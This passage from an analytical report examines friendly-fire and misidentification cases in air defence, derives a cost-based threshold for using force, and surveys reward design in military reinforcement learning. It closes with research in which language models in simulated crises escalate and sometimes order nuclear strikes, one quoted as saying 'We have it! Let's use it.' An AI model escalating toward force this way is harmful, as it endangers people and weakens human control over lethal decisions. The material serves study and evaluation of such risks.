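The last step was a recommendation. In the final minute and 40 seconds, the officer advising the captain on air defence told him that the aircraft had left its route and was descending fast toward the ship. The officer was relaying reports from a petty officer, who was eventually yelling them, and did not check the console directly in front of him, which showed the altitude rising. The large screens the captain watched could not show altitude in real time. Captain Will Rogers had already declined to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions to support the F-14 label. Now he had less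 than a minute to decide, and he fired. The information that reached him no longer included the doubts from each earlier step.

A military medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story misperceives whatever contradicts it. The two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much his mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that the reported descent had settled the decision to fire. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. The timing slightly supports Crist's view, since Rogers held his fire after the aircraft was labelled an F-14, then decided to shoot within about 30 seconds of the first report that it was descending. But the aircraft was also getting too close for Rogers to use his missiles.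 If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would not have saved the airliner, because the other cues were enough to make Rogers fire.

The crew's mistake also spread beyond the ship. Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Any official who had to choose a response in the first hours would have relied on the same error.

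### Why the same approach can mean different things

A track describes movement, and people with different intentions can produce the same movement. Suppose an aircraft flies toward a warship at 400 knots and does not answer the radio. Its pilot may be attacking, or testing how close an aircraft can get before the ship turns on its fire-control radar. The navigation equipment or the radio may have failed. The pilot may also be defecting and keeping silent to avoid alerting commanders at home. A more precise radar would measure the approach better, but the crew still would not know which explanation was true.

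Crowe's defence of Rogers shows that the usual cues prove little. An attacker might prefer a civilian corridor because it would confuse the target, and corridors covered more than half of the Gulf anyway. A civilian transponder code could be camouflage. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 had sent no IFF reply. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

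All of this is true, but it leaves a harmless pilot with no way to show that he is harmless. On this reasoning, the corridor, the code and the altitude could not clear Flight 655 because an attacker might fake them. Yet the crew treated its direct course and silence as signs of an attack, when an airliner could easily show both. A designer who writes rules this way builds a system whose estimate of danger can rise but hardly ever fall. To avoid this, the designer has to consider how often harmless aircraft show each cue, as well as how often attackers do.

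Some of the missing information is available outside the sensors, for example in a flight schedule, and some can be obtained by radioing the pilot. A radio warning also gives the pilot a chance to turn away, but it can cause harm. On 8 June 1988, another American warship, USS Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight almost continuously as it was landing at Dubai. The pilot made the turn that the ship demanded and immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers made a formal protest. A system that issues challenges automatically needs to account for other traffic in the area where it sends an aircraft.

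### Four cases, and where the error lay

Three other cases show errors at different points in the chain. The first is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and the familiar account of it relies heavily on what Petrov said decades later. Official inquiries have examined the other two.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. Hawley (2007) examined both losses for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The second jet was an American F/A-18. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the public summary of the inquiry into its loss does not explain why two batteries mistook the jet for a missile.

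In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy's investigation is 152 pages long, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes it at length.

| Case | What the system reported | What was true | What the system could do | Who caught the error, or could have |
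|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning system, 1983 | Five American missiles in flight | Sunlight was reflecting off clouds | Raise an alert, which an officer had to confirm | Petrov caught it |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, plus one stray military reply | An airliner was on its normal route | Track and display; the captain fired | The air-defence officer, by checking his console |
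| Patriot and Tornado, March 2003 | A missile heading for the battery's radar | A British jet was descending to its base with a faulty transponder | Classify the track; the crew fired in self-defence | The crew, by waiting, or headquarters, with a better link |
| Patriot and F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | An American jet was returning to its carrier | Classify the track; soldiers launched, breaking standard procedures | Unclear from the public summary |
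| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unreliable identification and position data on friendly aircraft | An American jet was about to land on its carrier | Track and display; the captain fired | The watch team, had it known that IFF was failing |

Only two of these five incidents, the Soviet alarm and the Tornado, are clear cases of a machine giving people wrong information. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 probably belongs with them, since Hawley says the jet was misclassified, but the cause has not been explained publicly.

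In the Vincennes case, people misread good data. Navy leaders had feared that Aegis would be blamed, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, but investigators found that its sensor data were accurate. Accurate data did not mean that the computer recognised an airliner, although Kahn and colleagues' study of West Point cadets suggests that it did. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Aegis had the right altitude and civilian code, and people had to work out what they meant.

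The Gettysburg's equipment was faulty, but investigators judged the captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

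These cases can't show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because a navy rarely investigates an aircraft that its crew identified correctly. Automation also had benefits in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Slower manual control might have spared the jets but let some of those missiles through.

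Early accounts can also blame the wrong part of the system. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether a crew, its software or both failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a fighter shot them down. If that is correct, a pilot may have made the mistake, and the incident provides little evidence about automated ground defences.

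### Context the system doesn't have

Petrov and the computer both had a report of five missiles, but Petrov also had an idea of how large a real first strike would be, which the satellites could not supply. His reasoning gave the right answer in 1983, but it would have failed against a small strike on Moscow's command posts. A designer who turned it into a rule, such as "ignore fewer than 20 missiles", would also tell an enemy how many missiles the system would ignore. Petrov did not expect his superiors to catch the error either. According to Arab News, he told the BBC's Russian service that if he had passed on the report, "nobody would have said a word against it".

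The Patriot crews lacked more basic context. Iraq's air force was not flying, so there was never a reason to fire at an airplane, as the physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. But a rule against shooting at aircraft would not by itself have saved the Tornado. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew did not think they were firing at an aircraft.

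Engineers had to account for the context earlier, when they wrote the criteria for identifying a missile. They had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land in Kuwait met them. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With narrower criteria, however, the system might not have recognized a missile that Iraq had bought in secret.

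The Gettysburg's crew had missed some of the planning that would have helped them interpret their screens. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and the crew took no part in planning that day's air strikes. When Houthi drones and missiles arrived earlier than expected, the crew had to distinguish them from returning American jets.

Even when context is available, a system may apply it too rigidly. American ships in the Gulf had received a schedule on 28 June 1988 that listed Flight 655 for Tuesdays and Sundays at 0620 Greenwich time. The airliner left on a Sunday, but at 0647, so a rule that clears only punctual flights would not have cleared it.

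### Conditions the system wasn't built for

Written rules have a weakness similar to distribution shift, a problem usually associated with learned models. Engineers designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but in the Iraq war the batteries had nine missiles to engage among some 41,000 allied flights. The Defense Science Board judged the operating methods, displays and software a poor match for those conditions.

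The operators' training had the same mismatch. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Giving those officers the final decision could not fully compensate for the software, because they were also unprepared for airspace crowded with friendly jets.

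Hawley reports that, before the failure, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and operators' training did not include the warning. Many users continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

Such a weakness is harder to find in a learned model. After the Tornado was lost, investigators could read Patriot's criteria and see why the jet had matched them. A drone's recognition model has no comparable list. Its training has adjusted a very large number of internal values until pictures of tanks produce the label "tank", and nobody can tell from those values how it will label a tank under snow or a tractor with a pipe on its roof. Unless its designers have given it a way to reject unfamiliar objects, it will assign one of the labels it was trained to use. The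 operator may not be able to detect the problem from the confidence score, since a model can give a high score to an image unlike any in its training.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this kind of weakness brittleness. A brittle system may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly outside them. He argues that an operator controls an autonomous weapon partly by predicting where it will fail and not using it there. With a learned model, the operator may be unable to make that prediction.

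Recent figures from Ukraine don't measure how much fog, camouflage or a change of season impairs recognition. CSIS reported that drones with automatic guidance reach their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, but this hit rate doesn't show how often the software picks the wrong object under those conditions. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia is not a clear test either, because its recognition of fuel tanks may have worked as intended. A buyer would need separate error rates for each condition, including tests on objects absent from the training pictures, because a model with a high average on one stretch of front in summer could be nearly useless there in January.

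### Checks that fail together

Two sensors that agree are better evidence than one only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado seemed to have several protections. The jet should have answered both an encrypted IFF query (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The battery should also have received a wider picture of the airspace from its headquarters.

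The Tornado's Mode 4 reply failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The other two protections depended on communications equipment that was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and lacked the wider air picture. The British inquiry thought the poor connection might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, which nobody had loaded. The late shipment may therefore have removed both protections, even though they appeared independent.

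The Gettysburg also lost several checks at once. Its IFF system was failing intermittently. Link 16, the data network through which friendly forces share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shooting. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too. These faults did not all have the same cause. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working, so they could easily mistake the lack of an IFF response for evidence about the aircraft.

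The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its fleet and told reporters it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. A second ship with the same software would therefore have been a weak check on the first. Scharre warns that a flaw shared by many autonomous weapons could make large numbers of them fail at once. The two Patriot batteries that misidentified the F/A-18 in 2003 may be a small example, but the public summary does not give enough detail to tell.

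People can also fail together. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the petty officer's belief that Flight 655 was descending. The investigators could not establish whether the three had reached that view independently. If they had heard it over the ship's internal voice circuit, their agreement was not additional evidence of a descent.

### Cues an enemy can fake

An enemy who knows which cues a system reads can imitate them. A transponder code, a route and an answer on the radio are the easiest to copy. A propeller drone can't match a missile's speed, though a missile designed to fly slowly might pass for something else. An enemy can also use deception to provoke a shot. A decoy that flies like a missile can make a defender waste ammunition or reveal a hidden radar, and if it flies close to an airliner, it may draw fire toward the airliner.

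Mode 4 replies are encrypted, which makes them much harder to copy than Mode 1 replies. But the more a system relies on a reply that only friends can send, the more dangerous it becomes for a friend whose equipment has failed. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. A system that accepted several weaker signs of friendship instead would be safer for a pilot with a broken transponder, but easier for an enemy to get past.

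The inquiries did not find that an enemy had deceived the system in any of these cases. But fear of deception did harm on the Vincennes, because it gave the crew a reason to discount true signs that the aircraft was civilian. A designer has to account for both the risk of being deceived and the risk of dismissing true signs. If dozens of airliners cross a region every day and enemies have rarely disguised themselves as airliners there, ignoring a civilian code will make the system more dangerous.

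### Writing the specification

A useful specification states what the absence of each cue can mean. "No IFF reply" could mean that the aircraft received the query and did not answer, that its transponder is broken, or that the ship's own receiver has failed. The software should display a receiver failure as a fault in the ship. The crew of the Gettysburg would then have had a reason to doubt their tactical picture before any aircraft approached.

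The specification should also define when a classification expires. The Tornado was beginning its descent when the battery fired, and the British inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the operators had waited, because its flight path was changing. They had about a minute to decide. A few more seconds of tracking could have helped more than another sensor. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the operators, so the waiting time has to depend on how close the object is and how well it fits the description.

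Several of the remedies investigators proposed are simple. Crowe wanted Aegis to show on its large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and giving the crew a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Defense Science Board recommended creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving Patriot's operators more control.

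Most of these measures help a defender recognise its own side, which can share codes and agree on routes in advance, but they do much less to identify anyone else. Flight 655 had no American code to send, and an Iranian fighter on a routine patrol would not have had one either.

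## Setting the threshold for force when information is incomplete

Cues make an attack seem more or less likely, but they rarely settle whether one is under way. Someone therefore has to set a threshold for force, which is how probable an attack must be before a system fires or recommends firing. A designer can derive this threshold by comparing the consequences of shooting at something harmless with those of holding fire against an attacker.

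### Deriving the threshold

Call the probability of attack p, the cost of a wrongful engagement F and the cost of a missed attack M, with both costs in the same units. If the system fires, there is a 1 − p chance that the contact was harmless, so firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. If the system holds fire, there is a chance p that it has let an attacker through, so holding has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the better choice when

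p × M > (1 − p) × F

and solving for p gives the rule: fire only if

p > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule for any choice between two classes. He points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer. Similarly, a ship can be right to fire at a contact that is probably harmless if failing to stop a real attack would be much worse than firing by mistake.

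M is how much worse it is to hold fire against an attacker than to shoot at it. An interceptor that stops only half of attackers therefore halves M, because the other half get through anyway. Elkan also warns that people easily measure losses and gains from different baselines. A designer who counts the ship as a loss from holding fire and also as a gain from firing counts it twice, which doubles M.

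### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1 per cent of the contacts a ship meets are hostile. Its warning system raises an alert for 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 contacts, the 100 hostile ones produce 95 alerts and the 9,900 harmless ones produce 495. Only 95 of the 590 alerts are real, so a contact that triggers an alert has about a 16 per cent chance of being hostile.

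Suppose the harmless contacts are mostly stray drones, so a wrongful shot wastes little more than an interceptor. With F = 1 and M = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or 9 per cent, and the system fires at every alert, even though about five in six shots hit something harmless. Over the 10,000 contacts, the loss is 495 from wrongful shots and 50 from the five attackers that raise no alert. The total of 545 is lower than the loss of 1,000 from never shooting.

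If the contacts include another country's military aircraft, a wrongful shot may start a war. With the same sensor and alert, but errors now weighted at F = 10 and M = 10, the threshold is 50 per cent and the system holds fire. Shooting at every alert would now produce a total loss of 5,000, five times the loss from never shooting.

A small chance of war is enough to make that difference. If one wrongful shot in 1,000 led to a war that did 9,000 times as much harm as the shot itself, F would rise from 1 to 10. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which analyses historical data on combat deaths, similarly finds that deaths on the scale of a nuclear war pose a growing risk even as their probability falls. Nobody has the records to estimate how often a wrongful shot starts a war, so F is partly guesswork. M can include a war too. When the battleship Maine blew up at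 Havana in 1898, Americans blamed Spanish saboteurs, and the furor started the Spanish-American War, though the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the explosion to the ship's own magazine.

### Base rates and training data

After an alert, the probability of attack depends as much on the base rate (how often that kind of contact is hostile) as on the sensor. The sensor alerts on 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so an alert multiplies the odds of attack by 19. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 99, and an alert raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16 per cent.

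Attacks are rare, so developers often train models on equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples. If a system keeps that balance as its starting estimate in the field, it begins with the odds of an attack at 1 to 1. The same alert then raises the estimated odds to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, and the system fires whether the threshold is 9 per cent or 50.

The designer can keep the balanced training set, because Elkan proves that a probability can be converted from one base rate to another without retraining the model. Here the designer multiplies the odds of 19 to 1 by 1/99 and gets the correct odds of 19 to 99. The conversion works only if hostile and harmless contacts each look the same in the field as they did in training. If real airliners fly less regularly than simulated ones, distribution shift will still distort the result.

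The designer also has to know the base rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because the evidence for them is thin. Suppose an officer knows only that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of contacts are hostile. An alert could then mean anything from a 2 to a 37 per cent chance of attack. If the threshold for force is 50 per cent, the system should hold fire across that whole range. If the threshold is 9 per cent, the right decision changes at a base rate of about half a per cent, so the officer doesn't know enough to tell whether the system should fire.

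In the Iraq war of 2003, the base rate was far lower than in the example. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to missile engagements at 4,000 to 1. With that mix of traffic, less than half a per cent of the example detector's alerts would have been real attacks. Patriot was much more accurate, shooting down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. Yet its two friendly-fire incidents made up 18 per cent of its engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. The Defense Science Board added that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

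A threshold can also be a software default that nobody chose. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for a machine-learning library, explains that a two-class model switches its label at an estimated probability of 50 per cent by default. The documentation calls this "most likely not optimal" for a given task. The default treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, a 50 per cent threshold makes a weapon hold fire too often rather than fire too readily.

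### The value of waiting

A system that can take another reading before deciding may avoid both mistakes, unless both readings are wrong. The table continues the example with a base rate of 1 per cent.

| Readings | Probability of attack | Threshold of 9% | Threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert | 16% | Fire | Hold |
| Two independent alerts | 78% | Fire | Fire |
| Two alerts, where half of all false alarms repeat themselves | 27% | Fire | Hold |
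| Two alerts, where the second always repeats the first | 16% | Fire | Hold |
| An alert, then an independent reading with no alert | 1% | Hold | Hold |

A second, independent alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 again, from 19:99 to 361:99. If both errors share a cause, such as one faulty transponder that misleads two sensors, the second alert would have appeared anyway once the first did, so it adds no information. A system that treats the alerts as independent then calculates a 78 per cent chance of attack, although the correct figure is still 16 per cent.

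Waiting can be better than firing even when the probability of an attack is already above the threshold. With F = 1 and M = 10, firing at once on all 590 alerts gives a loss of 495. If the system takes an independent second reading and fires only when that is also an alert, the loss falls to about 72. The second reading clears nearly all the harmless contacts, but it also wrongly clears about five attackers. These figures assume that no attacker hits the ship during the delay. Waiting is still better unless more than about 47 per cent of the attackers would do so.

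Statisticians call this procedure sequential testing. After each reading, the system can fire, dismiss the contact or look again. While waiting adds little risk, it should fire only at a probability well above F/(F + M), because firing has to be better than waiting as well as doing nothing. As time runs out, another look becomes less useful and the probability needed to fire falls, reaching F/(F + M) at the deadline. If F/(F + M) is 9 per cent, a system facing a 16 per cent chance of attack may therefore be right to wait with a minute left but to fire with two seconds left. A language model has no explicit threshold of this kind, so researchers have to test it in simulated crises to learn how it responds to deadlines.

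Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who must either warn a leader of an attack now or wait for more signals. The analyst estimates how far the enemy's preparations have gone, projects how soon an attack could come and weighs warning now against waiting for what later signals might reveal. A warning that leaves too little time for the planned response counts as a missed attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply the model to Pearl Harbor in 1941 and find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time. Silence can therefore be useful evidence if the analyst also knows how often fleets go silent when no attack is planned.

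The model needs some adjustment before it applies to weapons. A leader can cancel a false warning but can't recall a missile, so firing needs a higher threshold than warning does. Blum and Paté-Cornell also assume that the analyst and the leader agree on how harmful each kind of error would be. A captain and a government may not, because a missed attack would kill the captain's own crew, while an unwanted war would mostly harm people ashore. A captain who sets the threshold alone therefore has good reason to set it low.

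A defender can wait longer before responding if its forces can survive a first strike. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) considered four policies for answering a nuclear attack, including launch on impact and launch under attack. The choice among them depends partly on how reliable the warning system's information is. Waiting for impact removes nearly all doubt about whether an attack is real, but it is practical only if enough weapons and commanders survive to retaliate.

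### Where learned systems get their thresholds

An engineer can read and change the threshold in a rule-based system, but software trained by reinforcement learning may have no explicit threshold. It tries actions in a simulator and gradually comes to favour those that bring the most reward, so the developer sets F and M indirectly, through the rewards. Leaving F out of the rewards is the same as setting it to zero, which makes the threshold zero too, so any chance of attack justifies a shot.

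*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trains software to choose a target for each gun. The reward is zero unless a drone hits a protected zone, in which case it is negative, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the value of the zone. This is a careful measure of M, but the reward includes no penalty for a wrongful shot. The omission makes sense in the simulator, which contains only attacking drones. It would be dangerous if someone connected the trained software to a radar that also tracks rescue helicopters.

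Some developers do penalize shooting, though the penalty can be very small. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one policy loses 0.1 points for each shot and 5 for crashing or being shot down. If F were 0.1 and M were 5, the threshold would be 2 per cent. The comparison is rough because the penalty applies to every shot, including shots at real enemies.

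Rewards can also discourage waiting. *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) assigns each defender an attacker, deducts 0.01 points for every step that passes and awards 10 for an interception. A defender also earns points for closing the distance, so it scores less if it holds back to observe. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for a victory, deducts 1,000 for a defeat and gives nothing for any other ending. On that scale alone, a fight with a 51 per cent chance of victory has a higher expected reward than both sides flying home. Further rewards depend on the aircraft's angle and distance to its opponent. The aircraft therefore learns to manoeuvre for position, which the other side may take as a sign of hostile intent.

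An older case shows that a gap in the reward can shape behaviour. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes software for simulated dogfights organised by the Pentagon's research agency. The reward for its gunnery policies left out one of the angles between the aircraft, and the policies learned to attack from all sides, including head on.

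Developers can correct such gaps. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulator that deducts 2 points for destroying a friendly aircraft, the same as for being shot down. The developers chose both penalties to outweigh the reward for a kill. They set a penalty of 5 points for leaving the map, because that happened less often and a small penalty might have had little influence on training. The same reasoning supports a large penalty for shooting at an airliner, which may be very rare in a simulator. But aircraft in this simulator observe only the nearest opponent and the nearest friendly aircraft, so they cannot learn restraint toward neutral aircraft.

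Language models can inherit a similar assumption from how developers frame the task. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a language model to assign interceptors to "a set of incoming threats". If every contact is a threat by definition, the base rate is 100 per cent and no sensor reading can lower it. The model can plan the use of the interceptors well, but someone else must already have decided that the threats are real.

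These are all research systems, and a finished weapon could add a separate identification step before them. They are evidence of what developers tend to measure, but they don't show that any fielded weapon has overreacted for this reason. A buyer can check a weapon for this problem by asking how much the training reward penalizes a wrongful engagement and how many harmless contacts the simulator included.

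Even a system with a sensible threshold will fire too readily if its scores are overconfident. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the contacts rated at 80 per cent turn out to be hostile. Elkan explains that naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that treat every cue as independent, usually give scores too close to 0 or 100 per cent. In the worked example, a model that counted one error three times would report almost 99 per cent instead of 16 per cent.

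Elkan adds that these models usually rank cases correctly, so a developer can find a better cut-off by testing. His evidence covers only one simple family of models, so it can't show how overconfident a drone's recognition software is. Testing is also hard where attacks are rare. Nine missile engagements in a war are too few to show whether a score of 80 per cent is right 80 per cent of the time or only 50.

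### The opposite mistake

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The ship never fired a weapon. The official investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) provided in response to a records request, reconstructs the attack minute by minute.

The Stark picked up the Mirage on radar at about 20:58. At 21:02 an operator told the officer in charge of the ship's defence that the aircraft would pass within four nautical miles. A minute later the operator asked for permission to send a radio warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait". At 21:05 the aircraft turned toward the ship, but nobody in the control room noticed for about two minutes. By then the pilot was launching his first missile. The crew sent its first warning at 21:08, and the missile struck at 21:09. The officer had given "little or no credence"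 to the possibility of an attack, although the ship had received intelligence warnings of indiscriminate Iraqi attacks.

His starting assumption had some basis. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that Iraq had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and that neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship, though the missions had struck 40 other ships. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 300 would end in an attack on an American warship, and that attackers were 50 times as likely as others to turn directly toward the ship. The turn would raise the probability of attack from 0.3 to 14 per cent. A low base rate is a reason to start out calm, but the crew still had to update their estimate of the risk when the aircraft turned.

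A probability of 14 per cent might not have justified shooting down a pilot from a country that Washington was supporting, but it did justify less drastic measures. The same rule applies to any action, using the harms specific to that action. If an unnecessary radio warning does a harm of 0.01, and a warning would turn away half of the attackers who would otherwise each do a harm of 10, the threshold for sending one is 0.2 per cent. On these figures the crew should have warned the Mirage before it turned. Warnings can do harm, as the near miss over Dubai showed a year later, but usually far less than a wrongful shot.

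Three days earlier, another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had responded in this way when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles. The crew asked the aircraft by radio to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned toward the ship. The Naval Institute doesn't establish whether the preparations deterred the pilot, but they left the crew ready to defend itself without having to decide at once whether to fire.

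False alarms had also weakened the Stark's defences. The sailor watching for missile radars had switched off the audible alarm. He later said that it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. In the worked example, about five alerts in six are false, and a crew that hears such an alarm every day may also switch it off. A very sensitive warning system can therefore make a ship less safe.

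According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the Navy's investigator concluded that the USS Stark's systems, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit. Two weapons positions were empty shortly before the attack, and the ship's last-ditch anti-missile gun was on standby. A lower threshold for force would have done little good while nobody was ready to fire. Automation could have helped by immediately flagging the attacking aircraft's turn toward the ship, without needing permission to shoot.

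In the U.S. Department of Defense's report on the loss of Flight 655, Admiral Crowe listed the attack on the Stark among the background events. A navy that has just lost sailors to a missed attack may well give M more weight, though the report doesn't prove that this changed Captain Rogers's decision.

### When a quick response is an overreaction

A quick shot is correct if the probability of attack, calculated from a realistic base rate, exceeds F/(F + M) and no further reading could arrive in time to change the decision. It is an overreaction if the probability is lower, or if the defender could safely have taken another reading or could have dealt with the danger by giving a warning or turning.

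Even when the evidence looks strong, the decision to fire can depend on how much time is available. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado overreacted to the extent that they could safely have tracked it for longer. But they believed a missile was heading for them, so it is fairer to criticize the people who wrote the system's criteria and equipped the battery.

Crewed aircraft call for a much higher threshold than missiles do, so a system that uses the same threshold for both almost certainly has the wrong one for at least one of them. If F were the 290 people who died on Flight 655 and M the 37 who died on the Stark, the threshold would be 89 per cent. This is a rough guide, because a missile can kill a ship's whole crew and a wrongful shot can also start a war.

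The case for acting quickly is clearest when a missile is incoming. Once the Stark's lookout had recognised the first Exocet, the ship was clearly under attack, and shooting at the missile would have endangered almost nobody else. Firing the anti-missile gun and launching decoys at that moment would have been correct under any threshold discussed in this section.

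## Testing language models in simulated crises

Researchers test how readily a general-purpose language model recommends force by putting it in an invented crisis and recording what it chooses. They need such tests because the model has no threshold for force that an engineer can look up. In some of these tests, models have launched nuclear weapons, and in one, a model was so cautious that the other side took advantage of it.

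### How a test is built

A program sends the model a text that gives it a role, such as the leader of a country, and describes the country's forces, aims and rivals. The text also reports what has happened so far and lists the available actions. The model writes down its reasons and picks from the list. The program then works out the consequences, adds them to the text and starts the next turn.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment of this kind in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*. Each simulation had eight nations, all run by the same model. Each turn represented one day, and each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 27, including trade talks, private messages, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate language model summarised how these actions affected the simulated world. Some runs began in peace, some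 after an invasion and some after a cyberattack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

To score a run, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions by severity and gave the more severe ones exponentially higher weights. If each step up in severity multiplied the weight by ten, one action three steps up would count as much as a thousand actions at the lowest level. A model that is mildly hostile every day can therefore have the same average score as one that is peaceful in most runs but launches a missile in one. Readers of these scores also need to know about the sudden jumps.

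The experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. All five escalated at first by a statistically significant amount, and none significantly de-escalated across the simulations as a whole. GPT-3.5's escalation score more than doubled even when the simulation began in peace. In several runs the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rose by more than half in a single turn, while Claude 2 had far fewer such jumps. All the models tended to invest more in their armed forces, although disarmament was an available action. Their written reasons tended to treat military spending and deterrence as sources of security. A few runs included a full nuclear attack meant to end a conflict.

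The most violent model was GPT-4-Base, which ordered nuclear strikes a third as often as it sent messages to other nations. It justified one launch with the words "We have it! Let's use it." OpenAI never released it to the public and had not given it the usual training on human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Its behaviour suggests that removing this training is risky, but armed forces are more likely to use models that have had it. Of the other four models, only GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons, both rarely.

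### Comparing models with people

Rivera and colleagues used no human players, so their results can't show whether ministers and generals would have behaved better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same crisis. The human players were 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and played advisers to an American president.

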